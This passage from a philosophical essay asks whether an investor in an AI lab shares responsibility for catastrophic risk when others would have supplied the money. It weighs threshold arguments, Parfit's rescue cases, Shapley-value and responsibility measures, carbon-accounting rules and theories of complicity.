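The other exception is more realistic. Two things are "on a par" if neither is better but they aren't equal. Someone might feel this way about a job in philosophy and a job in journalism, and a sign of it is that an extra $100 for one job wouldn't settle the choice. Hedden changes the torture machine so that each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also turns it from throbbing to burning, or back again. Any two neighboring settings might then be on a par, so that no single switch makes things worse even though all of them together make things much worse.

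Even so, Hedden finds a reason not to flip a switch. Suppose that there are *n* people and that you have no idea how many of the others will flip. Flipping replaces a 1/*n* chance that nobody flips with a 1/*n* chance that everybody does, and leaves the chances of all other results unchanged. A decision theory called prospectism forbids that exchange, but rival theories allow it, and Hedden doesn't claim to settle which is correct. Under any of these theories, the limit that Kagan accepted still applies. People who know roughly what everyone else will do may also know that they are nowhere near a threshold.

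### When the harm is a probability

A rise in the probability of an AI catastrophe matters even if nobody can feel it. With 8 billion people at risk, a rise from 10% to 10.00001% amounts to the same 800 expected deaths. Most of this dispute is about pain, and it is natural to doubt that pain can get worse if nobody can feel the change. Parfit thought it plausible, though mistaken, to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but he didn't think it plausible to say that a very small chance is no chance.

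People who doubt Kagan's thesis about pain can still accept the argument about funding. Spiekermann takes the problem of unnoticeable harms more seriously than Kagan does in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014), and accepts that a long series of unnoticeable steps can add up to agony. Spiekermann still says that raising the probability of serious harm is surely wrong.

The argument also works if the danger rises smoothly instead of in steps. If every increase in computing power makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, $10 million is certain to add a small amount of risk, whereas in the block example it had a small chance of adding a larger amount. Suppose that 100 investors each withhold $10 million, nobody replaces them, and the probability of catastrophe falls by one in 100,000. Taken in order, the changes due to each withdrawal must add up to that total, so they can't all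 be zero. They may not be equal, but an investor who doesn't know which withdrawals mattered most has no reason to assume that their own was among the least important.

Nobody knows the exact probability of a catastrophe, and Dario Amodei's estimate was a range. An investor who can give only a range may still believe that both ends would be slightly higher if labs had more computing power. Hedden's parity could arise if the investor can't say whether the money raises or lowers the risk, or thinks it would bring both earlier medical advances and more danger and has no exact way to weigh one against the other. But those doubts apply to a billion dollars as much as to $10 million, so they don't support the excuse that the investment was small.

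### Tiny chances of enormous harms

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can produce strange advice. If a stranger threatens to kill a vast number of people unless you hand over your wallet, you might think the threat is almost certainly empty. But however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying seem right. Many people conclude that sufficiently small chances shouldn't guide our actions. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring them "discounting" and notes that it solves several stubborn problems. For example, moral theories in which some duties have no exceptions give little guidance if every remote chance of breaking a duty counts.

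Kagan assumes that consequentialists condemn acts with bad expected results. He doesn't say what justifies condemning these acts when most of them turn out to do no harm.

Parfit says it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million. He supposes that each component in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With, say, 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, the world would run this risk a million times in ten days. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, and engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million chance would be ignoring that entire risk.

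The same thing can happen in a funding round. On the invented figures above, each $10 million raises the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 million. A $65 billion round contains 6,500 investments of that size, which together raise the probability by 0.065%, or 5.2 million expected deaths. If all the investors ignored chances below one in a million, none of them would count any of those deaths. The result would also depend on how the investors divided the money. A fund that put in $1 billion would have to count its one-in-100,000 chance, but if it split into 100 funds of $10 million, each could ignore its part, even though the lab would receive the same money and buy the same computing power.

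The investor's situation also differs from that of the person facing the stranger, whose threat is itself almost unbelievable. Investors who accept a figure like Amodei's think a catastrophe from AI is quite likely, and only their own influence on it is tiny. Someone who thinks the catastrophe itself has one chance in a trillion has a better reason to distrust multiplying a tiny probability by a large harm.

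The estimate also depends on its inputs. If a block of computing power adds a thousand times less risk than the example assumes, the expected harm of the $10 million falls from 800 deaths to 0.8. That is a reason for an investor to treat the estimate as rough, but not to replace it with zero, since the true figure could also be higher. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, argues that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, and that people have to judge how bad the disaster would be to know whether it is. The 800 deaths include only people alive today, and the expected loss would be much larger if it also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction.

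## Dividing the total harm among those who fund it

The threshold argument gives no reason against investing if someone else would certainly have supplied the money. The other reply to the replaceability claim divides the investors' combined effect among them. Derek Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view, on which each contributor gets the credit or blame for an equal or proportional part of what they all produce.

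On the invented figures used earlier, a $65 billion round results in 5.2 million expected deaths, and a $10 million investment's share is 800 of them. That equals the investment's expected difference if nobody would replace the money. Unlike the expected difference, the share stays at 800 however many other investors are waiting.

Dividing the harm among funders is attractive because their shares add up to the total, whereas the differences they each make often don't. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and its fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that ten others will, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each was right that holding back would almost certainly have changed nothing. If blame depends on the difference each man expected to make, each has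 almost none, and even their combined blame is very small. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. Similarly, every investor in an oversubscribed funding round may truthfully say "I made no difference", and if responsibility depends on making a difference, none of them is responsible for the result.

The differences that individuals make can also add up to more than the total effect. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins two of three judges' votes. The debater and both judges each made the difference between winning and losing, so by the essay's count, three people are each responsible for the whole victory.

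### Parfit's miners

Parfit attacked the view in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* with two stories, which Carter retells for a general audience in *Dilemmas*. Parfit tells them in the first person, but here the rescuer is called Rosa.

In the First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Rosa can join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place on the platform, and the miners will live anyway.

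If Rosa joins, her equal share is 100 ÷ 4, or 25 lives. (Carter divides by five, as though the fifth person had also joined, and gets 20.) Both numbers are larger than ten, so a rescuer who wants the largest share will join. The miners then live, as they would have without her, and ten other people die.

In the Second Rescue Mission, four people must again work together to save a hundred, but there is no fifth person. Rosa could go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Her share of the joint rescue is still 25, so if she decides by comparing shares, she will leave and the hundred will die.

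| Mission | Rosa's choice | Her share | Total number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Joins the others | 25 | 100 |
| First | Goes elsewhere | 10 | 110 |
| Second | Joins the others | 25 | 100 |
| Second | Goes elsewhere | 50 | 50 |

In both cases, the option that gives Rosa the larger share has the worse result. Parfit concludes that she should consider the difference she makes. Her joining adds nothing to the first rescue and saves a hundred more lives in the second.

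The First Rescue Mission is a replaceability case. The fifth rescuer is in the same position as the next buyer in an oversubscribed share sale, and Rosa can't claim to have saved 25 people if somebody else would have taken her place. An investor can argue by the same reasoning that if a replaceable rescuer earns no credit, a replaceable investor deserves no blame. Parfit's argument therefore seems to remove one of the two replies to the investor's defense.

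### The same case with a harm

Harm might be different from rescue, so here is a matching case that involves harm. Suppose four people can open a dam by turning four wheels together, and the flood will kill a hundred people downstream. Three are already at their wheels. Rosa can take the fourth, and if she doesn't, a fifth person will. Everyone who turns a wheel earns a fee. Rosa would spend hers on medicine for ten people who will otherwise die, while the fifth person would spend it on himself.

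If Rosa turns a wheel, her share of the harm is 25 deaths, and she saves ten lives. Counted this way, the harm outweighs the good, so she should refuse. But if she does, the flood still kills the same hundred people, and the ten die as well. Her position resembles that of an investor who expects others to supply the money anyway and plans to give the profits to AI safety work, as Jaan Tallinn says he does with his.

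Many people would still hesitate to tell Rosa to turn the wheel, probably because they object to taking part in a killing at all. That objection doesn't require dividing the harm, and the size of her share doesn't explain the hesitation. If the dam had a thousand wheels and needed a thousand people to turn them, her share would fall to a tenth of a death and she would come out 9.9 lives ahead by joining, but helping to drown a hundred people would seem hardly any better.

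Now suppose that there is no fifth person, and that Rosa's fee would save 50 people. On the share-of-the-total view, she should join, because the 50 lives saved outweigh her share of the deaths, which is 25. But if she refuses, the dam stays shut, and 50 people die instead of 100. So the view can also be too lenient. If an investor supplies a tenth of a round that would collapse without it, it can't reasonably claim to be responsible for only a tenth of the harm the round funds.

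### Answering for it afterwards

A defender of shares can reply that Parfit was asking what Rosa should do, whereas shares measure how much each person has to answer for afterward. Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, distinguishes these two kinds of responsibility. People are retrospectively responsible if they deserve praise or blame for what they did, and prospectively responsible if it is up to them to make sure something happens.

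The reply is somewhat persuasive. If the four who opened the dam have to compensate the victims' families, someone must decide how much each of them owes. Basing each share on the difference that person made would not work when a replacement was waiting, because none of them made a difference and so nobody would pay.

But it is hard to keep blame after the act from affecting the choice beforehand. Torpman argues that people have a reason to avoid blame, other things being equal, and therefore a reason not to contribute to bad outcomes. If Rosa knows that she will be blamed for 25 deaths, she has a reason to refuse, and if she refuses, the ten people who need the medicine will die. The defender could say that nobody should blame Rosa if joining was the right choice. That seems sensible, but then people have to decide whether she acted rightly before assigning her a share, and Parfit's cases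 show that shares can't settle that.

Shares also give odd results in hindsight. Suppose Rosa joined the miners' rescue even though she knew about the fifth person, and ten people died elsewhere. Someone reviewing the day might admire her willingness to help, but wouldn't say she saved 25 lives, because her choice led to ten more deaths.

Blame also doesn't have to be divided into shares. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that people can be to blame for a collective harm that would have happened anyway if one of its causes was their "poor quality of will", which roughly means that they cared too little about what was at stake. Two investors who each put in $10 million could then deserve different amounts of blame if one ignored the danger and the other invested reluctantly to keep out someone worse.

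Courts don't always limit a wrongdoer's liability to a share of the harm either. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that each wrongdoer is therefore fully to blame. They think courts consider things other than blame when they set penalties, and that degrees of blame become relevant again when the one who paid seeks repayment from the others.

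Shares can also guide choices well. In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, only Rosa has an alternative. Suppose instead that each of the four rescuers could save fifty people alone. If all four leave, 200 people live instead of 100. But a rescuer who assumes that the other three will stay thinks that leaving would lose a hundred lives and save fifty, so all four stay. If they compare shares instead, each sees that saving fifty people alone is better than a 25-person share of the joint rescue, and they all leave.

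Dividing the harm into shares works better here because nobody has committed yet and everyone reasons the same way. A few acquaintances considering a lab's first funding round might be in that position. The approach is much harder to apply to someone buying stock in a public offering after thousands of strangers have placed their orders. Even the acquaintances could talk to one another and pick the best plan without computing anyone's share of the harm.

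So shares work better for dividing what a group already owes than for deciding whether to join the group. Dividing it still requires a way to compute the shares.

### Three calculations

Suppose a lab needs one investment to build a dangerous model, and six investors are each willing to supply all of it. One of them funds the lab, but any of the other five would have funded it instead.

The simplest method is to divide the harm by how much capital each investor supplied, ignoring anyone who might have replaced them. The investor who paid supplied all the money, so this investor is assigned whatever part of the harm belongs to the funders, and the other five are assigned none. If two investors had split the cost 30 to 70, their shares of that part would have been 30% and 70%.

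The Shapley value is a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the lab and the six investors arrive in random order, and that whoever completes a working combination gets the whole result. Each participant's share is the average over all the possible orders. An investor completes the combination only by arriving second, directly after the lab, because otherwise the lab is still missing or another investor has already supplied the money. With *m* investors:

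Each investor's share = 1/(*m* + 1) × 1/*m* = 1/(*m*(*m* + 1))

With six investors:

Each investor's share = 1/7 × 1/6 = 1/42

The lab's share is the remaining 6/7 of the harm. If the harm is 4,200 deaths, that makes 3,600 for the lab and 100 for each of the six investors. The five investors who never paid have the same share as the one who did, because the calculation depends on what each investor could have caused.

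Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blame because it is the only method that meets three conditions, as the game theorist Peyton Young proved in 1985. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Changing people's names must not change their shares. And if a person adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, that person's share must be at least as large in the first.

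Before dividing the blame, they work out how much there is. They start with how far the group could have lowered the probability of harm by coordinating, then reduce the figure if coordination would have been costly:

Group blame = fall in the probability of harm × (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and its size determines how much weight they get. Suppose that 100 investors could have lowered the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, at an extra cost of a quarter of *N*. The group's blame is 0.02 × 0.75, or 0.015, and if their positions are alike, each investor's share is 0.00015. Fishermen who don't share a language could hardly have coordinated, so they have very little blame to divide. Ease of coordination also matters for investors, because the few backers of a first round can talk to one another much more easily than the buyers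 in a public offering.

The same method can assign blame to people who did nothing to cause the harm. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a good bill. A member who voted for it still gets 0.022 of blame, out of 0.157 for the whole group, because she could have put pressure on the others. That may be reasonable for someone who could have prevented a harm, but it is harder to accept that an investor who was only willing to pay bears as much blame as the one who paid.

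Leaving out the five who didn't pay changes the result a great deal. With only the lab and one investor on the list, each has half. And the longer the list, the smaller the shares:

| Interchangeable investors | Each investor's share | All investors together | The lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 1/42 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 99 | 1/9,900 | 1/100 | 99/100 |

The replaceability claim therefore achieves most of its purpose for an investor with many potential replacements. That investor's share of the harm never reaches zero, but nearly all of the harm belongs to the lab.

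In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2018) instead measure a person's degree of responsibility. They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If that number is *k*, the degree is 1/(*k* + 1). If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

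These degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they can't be used to divide the total harm. But they do distinguish an actual cause from a pre-empted backup. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero, although his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's is 1/2, because one thing, Billy's throw, would have to change for the outcome to depend on hers. (It rises to 1 if the model allows for the possibility that Billy throws and misses.) Similarly, if each of the other five investors would certainly have stepped in when needed, the investor who paid has a degree of 1/6 and the other five have zero.

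| Method | The investor who paid | Each investor who didn't | The lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of capital | 1 | 0 | Not included |
| Shapley value | 1/42 | 1/42 | 6/7 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |

Investors rarely know how many others would fund a lab in their place. Chockler and Halpern account for this kind of uncertainty with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. An investor who thinks it equally likely that there are no replacements or five would have a degree of blame of (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/6), or about 58%.

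The measure does not always reflect the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election where one person controls 1,000 votes and can split them between the candidates, while another controls a single vote. The person with one vote can still have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because only the other person's choice has to change to make that vote decisive. This is a serious drawback in a funding round where one investor puts in $5 billion and another $10 million. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which both seem necessary for a moral judgment.

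### The rule banks use for carbon

Banks and investment funds already divide one kind of harm in proportion to capital. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, or PCAF, is an industry group that Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015. By November 2025 it had more than 670 members, all committed to reporting the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies they lend to and invest in. The current rules are in PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025). For a company listed on a stock exchange:

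Financed emissions = (amount held ÷ company value) × the company's annual emissions

Company value means the market value of all the shares plus the book value of the debt (and of any minority interests in subsidiaries). PCAF doesn't subtract the company's cash, though analysts often do when they value a company. Its example is a company with 50 in shares, 50 in debt and 20 in cash. PCAF values it at 100, so the shareholders and lenders each have half of the emissions. Subtracting the cash would reduce the value to 80 and give each group 50/80, or about 63%, so together they would report more than the company emitted.

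A bank that applied this rule to an AI lab would multiply its fraction of the company by the risk the lab creates. Nobody can measure that risk the way a company measures its fuel use, though the rule is otherwise easy to apply. The rule also doesn't show who supplied the money, because it uses the amount held at the end of the year. A fund that bought new shares in the spring and sold them in the autumn reports nothing, while whoever bought them from the fund reports the full fraction without having paid the company anything.

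Under this rule, a funder's share of the harm does not depend on whether someone else would have provided the money. If a bank sells its shares in a company to another bank, the seller's financed emissions fall and the buyer's rise, but the company may emit exactly as much as before. That is reasonable in a system for disclosing who holds what, but the figure does not measure how much harm a bank could prevent by selling.

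### Ten million dollars out of how much?

The result depends heavily on which total one divides the investment by. Anthropic put the gross proceeds of its share sales in November 2026 at about $119.5 billion, including the part that went to existing holders. An investment of $10 million was about 0.008% of that. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion, a round number for illustration, the same investment was about 0.0007% of its value.

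| Base | Amount | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | 8% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | 0.015% |
| Share sales, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | 0.008% |
| A company worth $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.0007% |

Neither of the last two figures is wrong, but they are shares of different harms. Someone who divides by the money raised in November should multiply by the risk which that money added. Someone who divides by the value of the whole company should multiply by all the risk that the company creates. Suppose that the November money adds 1 million expected deaths and the whole company adds 3 million:

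Share of the November money = 0.00837% × 1,000,000 = about 84 deaths

Share of the company = 0.00067% × 3,000,000 = about 20 deaths

The two would agree only if the company as a whole added about twelve and a half times as much risk as the November money. An investor who wanted a small number could mix them by multiplying the 0.00067% by the deaths from the November money alone. The result, about 7 deaths, has no sensible meaning.

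For an early backer, the choice between money and value has the opposite effect. If Anthropic's first round valued it at $1 billion, as Wei Dai remembers, $10 million bought 1% of the company. If later share issues halved that stake, the banks' rule would now assign the backer 0.5% of the harm, about 750 times the share of someone who bought $10 million of stock at a $1.5 trillion valuation. If only dollars paid in counted, their shares would be equal. Early money may well have mattered more, as one of Dai's commenters argued, but the banks' rule gives it a larger share only because the stock was cheap at the time.

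### Founders, staff and customers

The divisions so far assign all the harm to investors or split it between them and the lab as a single participant. But a lab consists of people, and it also needs customers. Under PCAF's rule, shareholders and lenders together account for 100% of a company's emissions. If the same rule applied to an AI lab's harm, a researcher who owns no shares would be responsible for none of it, however dangerous the work. A founder would be responsible only as a shareholder, and customers would not be responsible at all.

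Carbon accounting can do this because it allows the same tonne to be counted more than once. Companies also report emissions from their suppliers and from the use of their products, so the same tonne can appear in several reports, and PCAF acknowledges that its own rule adds to the double counting. That is acceptable when the aim is to show every company which emissions it is connected with. But shares were attractive because they add up to the whole, and with double counting they no longer do.

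To keep the total at 100%, someone has to decide how much of the harm to assign to investors, and facts about the money can't determine the right answer. Suppose founders and staff together get half, customers a quarter and investors a quarter. The $10 million investment's share then falls from 800 deaths to 200. Another person might assign 80% to the people who build the models, reasoning that they understand the danger best and could stop, which would leave investors with even less.

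The Shapley value doesn't avoid this decision, because it depends on how one lists the participants. With one lab and six interchangeable investors, each investor's share was 1/42. If the founders and the staff are listed as two separate participants, and the lab needs both, each investor's share falls to 1/168, even though nobody has done anything differently. This is because an investor now completes the combination only by arriving third, after both the founders and the staff.

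The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that some collective responsibility can't be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern, who disagree, report that he compared it to a stew. The flavor comes from the way the ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the onions. Similarly, training a frontier model requires both researchers and computing power, so one could credit either with all of the result or none of it.

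Comparisons between investors in the same round depend much less on how much of the harm is assigned to capital. If each investor's share of that harm is proportional to the amount invested, Amazon's share for its $5 billion in the Series H is 500 times the share for a $10 million investment, whether capital as a whole is assigned 10% of the harm or all of it.

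## Taking part in a harm without making a difference

Philosophers have proposed several principles that might justify objecting to Rosa's helping to open the dam when someone else would have taken her place. An investor who would certainly have been replaced is a hard case for all of them.

Suppose a lab sells ten places in a funding round for $10 million each, and can build a dangerous model only if it raises the full $100 million. Fifteen investors place firm orders. Ten get places and pay, and the other five are turned away. If any one of the ten had stayed out, one of the five would have taken the place on the same terms, and the lab would have built the same model.

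### Acts that together do harm

Parfit rejected the view that each person is responsible for a share of the total harm, but in *Reasons and Persons* he still held that an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his clearest case, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies, but both act wrongly because together they kill him.

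The principle is hard to apply without knowing which acts belong to the set. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that anyone can reply, "My act makes no difference, so it isn't one of the acts that do the harm." Parfit answered that the people who together do a harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. For the shooting, that group is the two gunmen. Requiring the smallest group excludes passersby, who could have acted differently without saving anyone.

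In the test round, this definition picks out the wrong people. The lab would have lacked enough money only if at least six of the fifteen investors had stayed out, and it doesn't matter which six. That makes 5,005 possible groups of six, and each investor belongs to 2,002 of them, whether or not that investor paid. One group consists of all five unsuccessful bidders and a single investor who paid. If the lab could have built the model with just $10 million, all fifteen would have had to stay out, and the harming group would be everyone who placed an order.

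A defender could accept this result, since the unsuccessful bidders did try to fund the lab. But if the model kills people, it is odd to say that someone who never funded the lab was one of those who together killed them. The principle does imply that the investors who funded it acted wrongly, even though others would have replaced them, but it gives no reason to judge them differently from the unsuccessful bidders. As Nefsky notes, Parfit admitted another problem in 1986: his attempts to define the group left out acts that can't make a difference by themselves, which were the acts he wanted to include.

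### Fairness to those who stay out

The philosopher Garrett Cullity thinks the wrong is unfairness to others who are doing their part. If a group ought to prevent a harm, and some members give something up to prevent it, a member who leaves the work to them treats them unfairly. Suppose each person at Parfit's torture machine can earn $50 by turning the current up a notch. If most of them refuse the money so that the victim won't suffer, someone who takes it enjoys a benefit that the others gave up. Torpman groups Christian Baatz, who writes about individual duties to cut emissions, with Cullity.

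Similarly, a few people who worried about AI turned down shares in AI labs that would have made them rich. An investor who has the same worry but buys the shares gets the profits that the others gave up for a common purpose.

But the test round has enough willing investors to fill every place, so any restraint has already failed. Cullity accepts that a group can have a duty without each member having one. Someone who declines to start a joint effort isn't taking advantage of anybody. So if all fifteen investors are eager to buy, none of them has an obligation of fairness to stay out. They could have one only if other people had already refused on principle.

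Nefsky argues that even then, fairness can't be a reason to stay out unless staying out would do some good. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, eight people need to get a car up a hill, and six would be enough to push it. If two of them sit and watch, the others have to push harder, which is unfair. Nefsky adds a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. Pushing can't be his fair share because it doesn't help, though he may owe the others some more useful job. Staying out of a funding round that will fill anyway is like Small's pushing, because it doesn't help either.

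If it is unfair simply to have something that others gave up, then, as Nefsky observes, people with water to spare for the thirsty would have as much reason to pour it on the ground as into the cart. An investor could likewise remove the unfairness by buying the shares and giving away the profit, as Tallinn says he does. That may be a good use of the money, but it doesn't show that anyone should stay out of the funding round.

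### Joining in

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on what people intend. People act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project, and each is then answerable for what the group does. Corey Katz, in an article on consumer complicity in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), explains the view with Kutz's example of the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The destruction might have been just as bad without any one airman. But each airman knew the plan and did a part in it, so each is partly responsible, even one who opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonorable discharge.

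Katz doubts that shoppers take part in a company's actions in this way. Someone who buys a dress from a big store wants the dress and doesn't share the staff's goal of selling goods at a profit. Investors are more like the airmen. They usually want the lab to build and sell successful models, because their returns depend on it, and a lead investor may help with the planning. On Kutz's view, an investor in the test round who shares the lab's goal is answerable for the harm the lab could be expected to do, even if others were waiting to invest.

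A person can be answerable for a harm without having acted wrongly. In another of Kutz's examples, two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz thinks the friend who fetched the drinks owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, despite having done nothing wrong. A torturer, unlike this friend, expects the harm. But Nefsky asks why joining in should be wrong for someone who also knows that it will add nothing to the harm.

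She also doubts that people at the torture machine always mean to take part in the torture. Someone who turns up the current only after learning that it will make no difference may just want the $50. An investor could also claim to just want a return, but less convincingly, because the investor makes money only if the lab does well, while the $50 doesn't depend on the victim's pain.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren hold that people take part in a harm, whatever their intentions, if they and enough others add to what causes it. Drivers, for example, add greenhouse gases to the air. Each investor who paid the lab took part in this sense and so had a reason not to pay.

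Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, answers with an example about a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Three walkers want to feed two starving hikers. One has $5, another has $10, and the third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars with their $15, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. Yet on Wieland and van Oeveren's view, the third walker has a moral reason to put the quarter in.

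Nefsky's example with a harm is just as much of a problem for them. A villain opens the locks of a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and a rescuer jumps in to save him. Her body raises the water by an amount too small to matter, so by their definition she takes part in the drowning. It is hard to believe that this harmless rise gives her any reason to stay on the bank, even if, as they could say, her reason to save him is stronger.

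If adding any amount is enough to take part in a harm, an investor who puts in $1 takes part as fully as Amazon did with $5 billion. Wieland later revised the view so that the reason not to take part gets stronger as the harm becomes more certain. An investor whose place is certain to be filled by someone else would then have an especially strong reason to stay out. Nefsky thinks this is backwards when people can still prevent the harm, though she allows that the revised view might suit cases where they can't.

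### Contributing to someone else's wrong

Katz thinks people can be complicit without joining in. He uses Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's definition, on which people are complicit if they knowingly contribute causally to someone else's wrongdoing. He argues that a contribution doesn't have to make a difference. Suppose 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made a difference, but Katz judges that each of them helped cause the death and acted wrongly.

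A test from legal theory supports this judgment. It counts an act as a cause if the act is a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Torpman gives the example of five people who act when four would have been enough. Each of them belongs to a set of four that would not have been sufficient without them, so each contributed.

In the test round, the ten payments were just enough to fund the model, so every investor who paid contributed to it. The five unsuccessful bidders paid nothing and so did not contribute. The test therefore separates the two groups, which Parfit's definition could not do, but only if it is applied to payments. Any ten of the fifteen orders would also have been enough to fill the round, so applying the test to orders would again count the unsuccessful bidders as contributors.

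Lepora and Goodin measure how wrong it is to be complicit by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. Katz agrees that size matters, and infers that a very small contribution, even to slavery, may be only slightly wrong. In his example, Carla is considering a dress made by slaves. If a fairly made dress is just as nice and costs the same, she should buy that one. But if the fairly made dress costs three times as much, and she is buying clothes for her daughter on a tight budget, it may not be wrong overall to buy the slave-made one.

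An investor who funds a tenth of a round contributes much more than Carla, and few people with $10 million to invest have an excuse like hers. But multiplying by the size of the contribution is close to dividing up the harm and can mislead people in the same way, as in Parfit's rescue cases.

Katz also considers reasons that don't depend on the size of the contribution. One is integrity. The philosopher Kwame Appiah suggests that some people want to sell their shares in a wicked business because owning them is at odds with who they think they are, even if selling has little or no effect. This reason would apply equally to people who bought Anthropic shares on the stock exchange and gave the company no money. Another reason is respect for the victims, since someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong may show too little concern for the people it harms. Katz thinks of this disrespect as a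 kind of offense, less serious than a clear moral wrong.

On Katz's view, the investor in the test round is complicit and has some reason to stay out, but other considerations could outweigh that reason. If the danger is that people will die, the appeal to integrity also has an odd focus, because it concerns the investor's character more than those people's lives.

### Helping when nothing depends on one person

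Nefsky thinks that appeals to fairness and participation seem plausible largely because people implicitly assume that each act is of some use. In her own account, she tries to justify that assumption by arguing that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions under which an act can help bring about a result even if it makes no difference. When the person acts, it must be possible that the result will fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. It must also be possible that the result will happen at least partly because enough people do. An election meets both conditions because a candidate may lose for lack of votes or win by having enough. Each vote can therefore help, even if the candidate wins by thousands.

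Many funding rounds meet these conditions too. While a lab is still looking for money, it may fail for lack of investors or succeed because enough of them agree to invest. An investment can then help cause whatever danger the money creates, even if no single investment turns out to be decisive, and this gives the investor a reason not to make it.

The test round fails the first condition because it cannot fall short. Asker describes passengers bailing water out of a ship whose infallible pumps will start just in time if the passengers are too slow. Their bailing may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous, since the ship was never going to sink. The five waiting investors are like the pumps, so the reason not to help fund the round disappears.

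Nefsky accepts results like this. She imagines a version of the desert story in which a machine is certain to fill the cart whatever anyone pours in. She argues that people should have less reason to give their water in that version than when the rescue depends on them. She treats the question of why anyone should stay out of an inevitable harm as a separate problem, and gives the example of George the chemist, who many people think has a strong reason to refuse the weapons job. Nefsky partly shares this intuition. She thinks there is at least some reason not to be the last person to turn up the current at the torture machine, even if the victim's full agony is already inevitable.

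Nefsky's account answers an investor who merely expects someone else to pay, but leaves open what to say to one who is certain of it. Asker argues that it doesn't fully solve even the first problem. Nefsky objected that the expected difference may be too small to outweigh a minor pleasure, and that some collective harms may have no thresholds. According to Asker, Nefsky's own account doesn't meet the same standards, because it fails to give people a weighty enough reason across the full range of cases. Asker's objection has some force for investors, because Nefsky's two conditions require only that each result is possible. They don't distinguish a half-empty funding round from one that has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling short.

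Hindriks (2021), in *The problem of insignificant hands*, asks for more than a possibility. On his account, people have an obligation to contribute to a good outcome only if three conditions hold:

- Their act raises the probability of the outcome by enough.
- The outcome is likely enough overall.
- They have adequate reason to believe both of these things.

How much is enough depends on what is at stake and how burdensome the act is. People can stop searching a mall for a child's lost teddy bear after an hour, but they must keep looking for a lost child, even if the chance of success is the same.

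In the test round, the good outcome is that the lab doesn't get the money for its model. If one investor stays out, the probability of that outcome is still zero, so the investor has no obligation to stay out. Hindriks gives the example of three hikers who can save a fourth from dying of thirst only if all three give her their water. If one refuses and nobody can change his mind, the other two may keep theirs.

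Hindriks disagrees with Nefsky about small chances. She thinks a remote chance of helping gives a person at least a weak reason to act, while he thinks there is no reason if the prospect is too poor. With human extinction at stake, however, even a very small chance might be enough on his view. His account is therefore lenient toward investors only when others would almost certainly invest in their place.

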